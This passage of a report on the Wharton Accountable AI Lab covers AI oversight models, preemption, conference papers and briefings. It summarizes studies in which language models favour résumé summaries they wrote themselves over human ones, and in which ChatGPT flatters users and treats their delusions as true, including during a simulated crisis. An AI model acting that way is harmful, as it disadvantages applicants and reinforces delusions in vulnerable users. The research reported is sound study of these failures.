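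Werbach and Conti-Brown promised "anti-lessons" along with lessons, but the series' headings don't name any. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 would be a strong candidate, since it shows that a bank can collapse even when it has examiners. Tarullo (2026) notes that a congressional subcommittee chair, an official of the Government Accountability Office and a representative of the largest banks' trade association all criticized the bank's supervision. He also recalls a fair degree of consensus that weak, outdated rules and the banks' own failures were more to blame for the 2008 crisis than supervisors were. AI supervision could also fail if the rules are inadequate.

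The series also published replies by other scholars and writers. Cary Coglianese, a Penn law professor and Lab affiliate, opened his reply, in Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese's *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the variety of AI tools, uses and harms. That variety limits the analogy with banking. Banks are similar enough for examiners to learn how they work, but an examiner who understood a hospital's diagnostic software would know little about a retailer's cameras. Supervision looks more practical for the few frontier developers, the group SB 1047 covered. Jeremy Kress of the University of Michigan contributed a post on the design of American financial regulation and its lessons for AI.

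Tim O'Reilly, an earlier guest on Werbach's podcast, disagreed with the usual focus on models. In *AI regulation* (O'Reilly, 2025), he compared this focus to relying on crash tests for car safety while ignoring driving licenses, speed limits and insurance. He also thought safety experts worried too much about outside criminals and too little about the AI companies' own incentives. For example, persuasiveness counts as a risk today, but a company that depends on advertising might decide to increase it.

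O'Reilly expanded the disclosures he had called for on the podcast to include what companies spend on safety, how often users try to get around safeguards and how often they succeed. He thought it was too early for strict limits on conduct. Investors and business partners could study the figures, and he suspected this would bring far more oversight than a central AI auditing agency. His model is closer to securities regulation than to bank supervision, which is largely confidential. One important gap is that investors care about harm that will cost the company money and may overlook harm that falls on other people.

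### The states and Washington

In early 2025 Werbach told The Philadelphia Citizen that a deregulatory government in Washington would have particular reason to pass an AI law. Without one, regulation would be left to the states, and the more they legislated, the more pressure there would be for federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides theirs. He was forecasting this, not endorsing it. He also said the European Union would not back away from its AI Act just because the United States took a different view. The EU has kept the Act, despite delays.

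Werbach's forecast of pressure for federal preemption held up well. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a preemptive federal law. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) reported that the framework also covered children's online safety, intellectual property and workers' AI skills, and asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI." Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) stressed that the framework changed no law and told companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal requirements.

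The framework fits poorly with creating a new AI supervisor, although Congress could in principle give examiners' powers to an existing agency. Werbach and four other Penn professors discussed the framework on April 29, 2026, in a webinar that Coglianese moderated. The program in Penn AI's *Trump's AI Policy Framework* (2026) covered preemption, innovation, privacy and the effects on workers, but did not attribute a position to any panelist.

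### Werbach in 2026

According to the summary of his August 12 interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Companies Regulate Themselves?* (2026), Werbach explains why self-regulation by companies is not enough and what governments need to do as the technology advances. On October 7, he discussed the growing risks of AI in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point* (2026). Its summary more cautiously describes government regulation as something that "may be necessary" to keep frontier AI in check.

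This is firmer, at least in tone, than his 2024 posts, in which he said most of the big labs were seriously committed to safety and warned only that voluntary efforts sometimes fall short. The wording is Wharton's, however, and neither summary specifies a law or an agency. The 2024 posts are more specific. Werbach liked that SB 1047 was more modest than mandatory licensing of AI models, and he wanted liability rules to work alongside such regulation.

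Finance had meanwhile become a common model for AI oversight. Harker (2026) made the comparison in American Banker, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*. Lawfare reported that the executive branch was considering a self-regulatory organization for AI. Under Lawfare's version, all frontier developers would have to follow the organization's rules, a government agency would oversee it, and appeals would go to federal court. Companies would not be left to regulate themselves, but industry funding could still compromise the organization. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares such funding to the system in which banks and other issuers paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

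## What research, analysis and events has the Lab produced?

Since January 2025, the Lab has mostly produced events and short briefings for business readers. Its largest project was a February 2026 research conference whose program listed 24 papers, only one of them from a member of the Lab.

### Papers by the Lab's own people

That paper was *The AI Explainability Gap* by Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Lab. The Lab's conference program, *Accountable AI Research Conference*, lists the paper's title but no abstract.

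Bhargavi Ganesh, the postdoctoral researcher, has published more on AI governance, although she did this work before joining the Lab. In *Publications*, she summarizes a 2025 study of hospitals that she wrote with Daniel Schiff and Stuart Anderson. They interviewed 22 healthcare practitioners in the United States and Britain who had helped govern AI in radiology departments or professional societies. Hospitals differed in their resources, their AI expertise, and the duties and membership of their AI committees. Some clinicians had volunteered for governance work and struggled to get anything done across departments. Staff were still working out who is responsible for an AI system's results and who monitors its performance.

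The interviewees recommended simpler guidance, better training and centralized monitoring. Monitoring would be hard for one hospital alone. If a hypothetical program missed one more tumor per 1,000 scans than it should, a hospital that reads 2,000 scans a year would have two extra misses, which could easily be chance. Fifty such hospitals pooling their records would have about 100. The study probably makes hospitals look better organized than they are, because it interviewed only people with governance experience, which excluded hospitals with no AI governance.

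In an earlier book chapter (2023), Ganesh and the philosopher Shannon Vallor discuss the "responsibility gap", the problem that an AI system can cause harm when no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. They argue that people build responsibility as a form of care owed by those with power to those who are vulnerable to it. Steamboats, consumer finance and pollution all created similar gaps, which gave people a moral and political reason to create new kinds of responsible agents. This is a good answer to the claim that AI makes responsibility impossible. It is less useful for deciding how much a hospital and a software company should each pay when a patient is harmed, since both have power over the patient.

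Rory Van Loo's Wharton School profile mentions his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee on big technology companies but does not highlight any paper on AI. Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown published their series on bank supervision in their own newsletters, so it is not a Lab publication.

### The February 2026 conference

Werbach and Van Loo organized the conference, which took place at Wharton on February 6. Researchers applied with abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words, and a committee of 25 scholars, 22 of them from outside Penn, reviewed them. According to the Wharton Accountable AI Lab's *The Wharton Accountable AI Research Conference Asks Who Should Govern AI*, more than 160 submissions came in, so at most 15 percent succeeded. (The Lab used generative AI to help write this account, and says that staff at the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reviewed it.)

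Half of the 24 presenters at the Accountable AI Research Conference listed a law school affiliation. Their subjects included class actions over AI harms, prices that sellers set by surveilling customers, and who is to blame when an open-source system fails. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota used cybersecurity to examine how far liability and insurance can make AI safe. The call for papers invited work that could influence business or government, and listed fees of $200 for professors and $500 for people from industry.

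Two panels opened the day. The first was about where regulation should apply. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, and Alex Engler, who directs the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, both wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, housing and insurance, rather than the underlying models. Engler argued that an algorithm that values houses and one that helps a college choose students can go wrong in very different ways, so a rule that suits one will probably be too vague for the other. Chilson compared AI models to hammers, saying that a manufacturer could perhaps make a hammer that nobody could use as a weapon, but it would be bad at driving nails.

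Their argument works well for ordinary harms. An employer that buys a screening tool knows what jobs it is filling and who applied, and the model's developer knows neither. Discrimination law already applies to the employer, and regulators have decades of experience with it.

Catastrophic misuse is different. If someone asks a general chatbot for help making a pathogen, no employer, landlord or insurer is involved, and the use that a law would prohibit, mass murder, is already illegal. The developer may be the only party able to refuse the request or notice a pattern of them before anyone gets hurt. Chilson's hammer is a poor comparison here because a hammer can do only limited damage. Governments do control some useful products with worse misuses at the source. American pharmacies, for example, have to limit and record sales of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that criminals turn into methamphetamine.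 This inconveniences people with colds, just as a chatbot that refuses questions about viruses will inconvenience some biologists. Chilson is right that safeguards have such drawbacks, but they are justified if the harm is large enough.

So the case for regulating uses is good for most AI but fails for a small number of very capable models. Werbach made roughly this distinction when he defended SB 1047. A speaker who held that view would have made the panel more useful, since Chilson and Engler agreed on the main question.

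They also discussed state legislation. Chilson cited a rise in state AI bills from fewer than 200 in 2023 to well over 1,200 in 2025. Engler thought the resulting patchwork of state laws was imperfect but better than "functionally no governance." In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) give a similar figure for 2025 and add that almost 150 of the bills, about one in eight, became law. They also complain that the press uses "AI legislation" for bills on subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI.

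### Governance inside Microsoft, HCLTech and IBM

Werbach moderated the second panel, on company practice. Sarah Bird of Microsoft, Heather Domin of the IT services company HCLTech and Radha Iyengar Plumb of IBM, who is the Lab's senior fellow, described governance teams that operate more like startups than established departments. They agreed that the field is young. Domin said that leading companies had moved from abstract principles to concrete policies, but that most businesses had barely started.

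Bird said that Microsoft used to have a handful of teams releasing AI products and now has thousands doing so each year, which forced it to change how it tests and oversees them. AI agents, programs that take actions for a user, make testing and oversight harder. Anyone in a company can build one in minutes, and Bird said her own business program manager was doing so. A review that begins when engineers submit a product for release won't cover agents that people outside engineering build. Werbach's advice to keep an inventory of AI systems, including unofficial ones, would help, but companies would need to update it almost continuously.

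The panelists also said that customers, as well as regulators, were driving spending on responsible AI. After ChatGPT came out, corporate boards that had shown little interest in AI ethics began asking Microsoft for two-hour briefings before starting a project. Domin said her clients' requirements had stayed strong despite changes in US regulation. These accounts are useful because the panelists deal with the buyers, but their employers all benefit if customers believe them. Customer demand also protects the customer first. When a company buys hiring software, the company is the customer, and rejected applicants have no say in the contract.

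### Two papers from outside the Lab

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines whether AI models prefer résumés that they wrote themselves, and shows how an applicant could lose out without anyone noticing. The researchers work at the University of Maryland, the National University of Singapore and Ohio State. The Lab gave Xu a place on the program but had no part in the research.

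The researchers began with 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the summary from each résumé and had several models write new ones from the rest of the document. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, one it had written and one by a human. The researchers controlled for differences in the writing, such as length and tone, and had 18 people judge a sample without knowing who wrote each summary.

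Across the major models, the bias against human writing ranged from 67 to 82 percent, measured as the gap between the probability that a model picks its own summary and the probability that it picks the human's. At 82 percent, a model picks its own summary about 91 times in 100 and the human's 9 times. Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly favored its own text over a Llama model's, while GPT-4o did not consistently favor its own text over other models'.

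The researchers then simulated shortlisting and found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. In the basic comparison, though, the models compared only the two summaries, without a job description, so the advantage may be smaller when software reads whole applications for a specific job.

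The bias fell by 17 to 63 percent when the model was told to ignore a résumé's origin, or when its vote was combined with those of smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own writing. An employer could try either remedy today. An audit for race or sex bias would miss the problem. The paper also supports Engler's position, because the unfairness depends on which tools the applicant and the employer each use, so testing one model on its own might not reveal it.

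Ben Hawriluk presented *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which studies a problem that is harder to fit into a law about uses of AI. The paper tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Most of its authors are at Princeton and none is at the Lab. They used 14 opening prompts, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur, and had another AI model play the user for 20 turns. They ran each prompt on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, through both the ordinary chat website and the programming interface (API) that researchers generally use, for a total of 56 conversations. Student assistants copied the messages into the website by hand and scored each reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true.

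ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed more bad behavior on the website than through the API, but the gap was smaller. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much bad behavior as ChatGPT-5, but ChatGPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per reply. In one conversation, ChatGPT-5 kept chatting encouragingly while the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital.

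Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with those of a project from August. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the change. An annual audit, such as SB 1047 would have required, could easily miss a change like this.

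The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviors). The conversations were also shorter than many real ones, and the chatbots had no memory of earlier chats. The large differences between the website and the API are still hard to dismiss, because the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. These differences suggest that regulators should test the product people actually use. But rules limited to employment, housing and insurance would not cover conversations in which people confide in a chatbot.

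### The briefings

The Wharton Accountable AI Lab lists six briefings on its main page, without authors' names. Three explain how a new law or legal dispute affects companies, one covers the European Union's postponement of some AI rules, and two draw lessons from incidents.

The Lab's briefing on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI described the code as the clearest signal yet of what regulators would expect from companies. The advice was sensible, but the signal has not been very clear on one important duty, the requirement in Article 55 of the EU AI Act that developers of the most capable models report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software code. OpenAI has also not said whether it told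 the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. A company that followed the Lab's advice and read the code closely could still be unsure what to report.

In its briefing on the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the AI Act, the Lab argued that a law about fundamental rights was turning into "a form of industrial policy." It cited a provisional agreement to delay the deadlines for high-risk systems. That delay is now law, and the new deadlines are December 2027 and August 2028. But the same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban clearly protects individual rights, so the Lab's description was too sweeping. The version of the briefing's opening on Wharton's news page adds a milder and more accurate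 sentence about the institutional and economic difficulty of putting principles into practice.

The Colorado briefing covers a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a state law on AI discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and healthcare. The US Department of Justice joined the case in April 2026. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement while the case continued, about two months before the law was due to take effect. The Lab presents the case as an early test of whether states can keep regulating advanced AI, but it could also restrict Congress. One of xAI's arguments is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to change what its chatbot says. Because the First Amendment also limits federal law, a win on that ground would mean Congress could not pass the same requirement. A ruling that Colorado had interfered with interstate commerce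 would restrict only the states.

The Lab correctly introduced California's SB 53 as the first US statute focused specifically on AI safety. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is twice the dollar figure in SB 1047. However, the first paragraph under the SB 53 headline on Wharton's news page comes from the briefing on the EU code, a careless mistake in material for managers who need to know which law applies to them.

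One of the incident briefings covers data exposures through AI chat systems at a retailer and a consulting firm in early 2026. The other covers several serious outages on Amazon's retail site in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. The Lab uses the outages to discuss the governance of AI agents. Large websites also fail for ordinary reasons, so the outages support the Lab's advice only to the extent that an AI tool caused them. Bird's account of agents that bypass review supports the same advice more firmly.

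### The Forum and the workshops

The Lab has also started an outlet for other people's scholarship. *Wharton Accountable AI Forum* announces a series of short essays that present current academic research to policymakers, companies and the public. The announcement invites submissions but names no essays or authors. The Lab has received more than 160 conference submissions, so it has many potential contributors to ask.

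The Lab's first event was the Penn AI Governance Workshop on April 4, 2025. In May it held Global Perspectives on AI Governance at Peking University in Beijing, with the Penn Wharton China Center and Peking University's Guanghua School of Management. Xin Dai, a Peking University scholar, later served on the committee that chose the conference papers.

The Responsible AI & Analytics for Insurance Workshop of June 9, 2026, should probably be counted as Wharton's event rather than the Lab's. Wharton published its report on the workshop alongside the Lab's briefings, but named the hosts as the Wharton School and the business school of UNSW, a university in Sydney. Wharton's senior vice dean for research opened the day, which covered fair pricing, climate risk and the affordability of insurance. The Lab does not include the workshop in its own list of events, although it does include an April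 2026 webinar hosted by two other Penn groups.

### The surveys and reports planned at launch

When the Lab opened, Werbach told Burnley that it would survey and interview companies about how they govern AI and publish reports on the results. By August 2026 the Lab listed no such survey or report. It had brought companies together, as he also promised, and the industry panel and his podcast include information about company practice. But people who speak publicly tend to come from companies with progress to report, and Werbach had said that most of the firms he talked to were struggling. Those firms would be more likely to answer questions in confidence than in public. Ganesh and her colleagues have already done a study of this kind in hospitals, with only 22 interviews.
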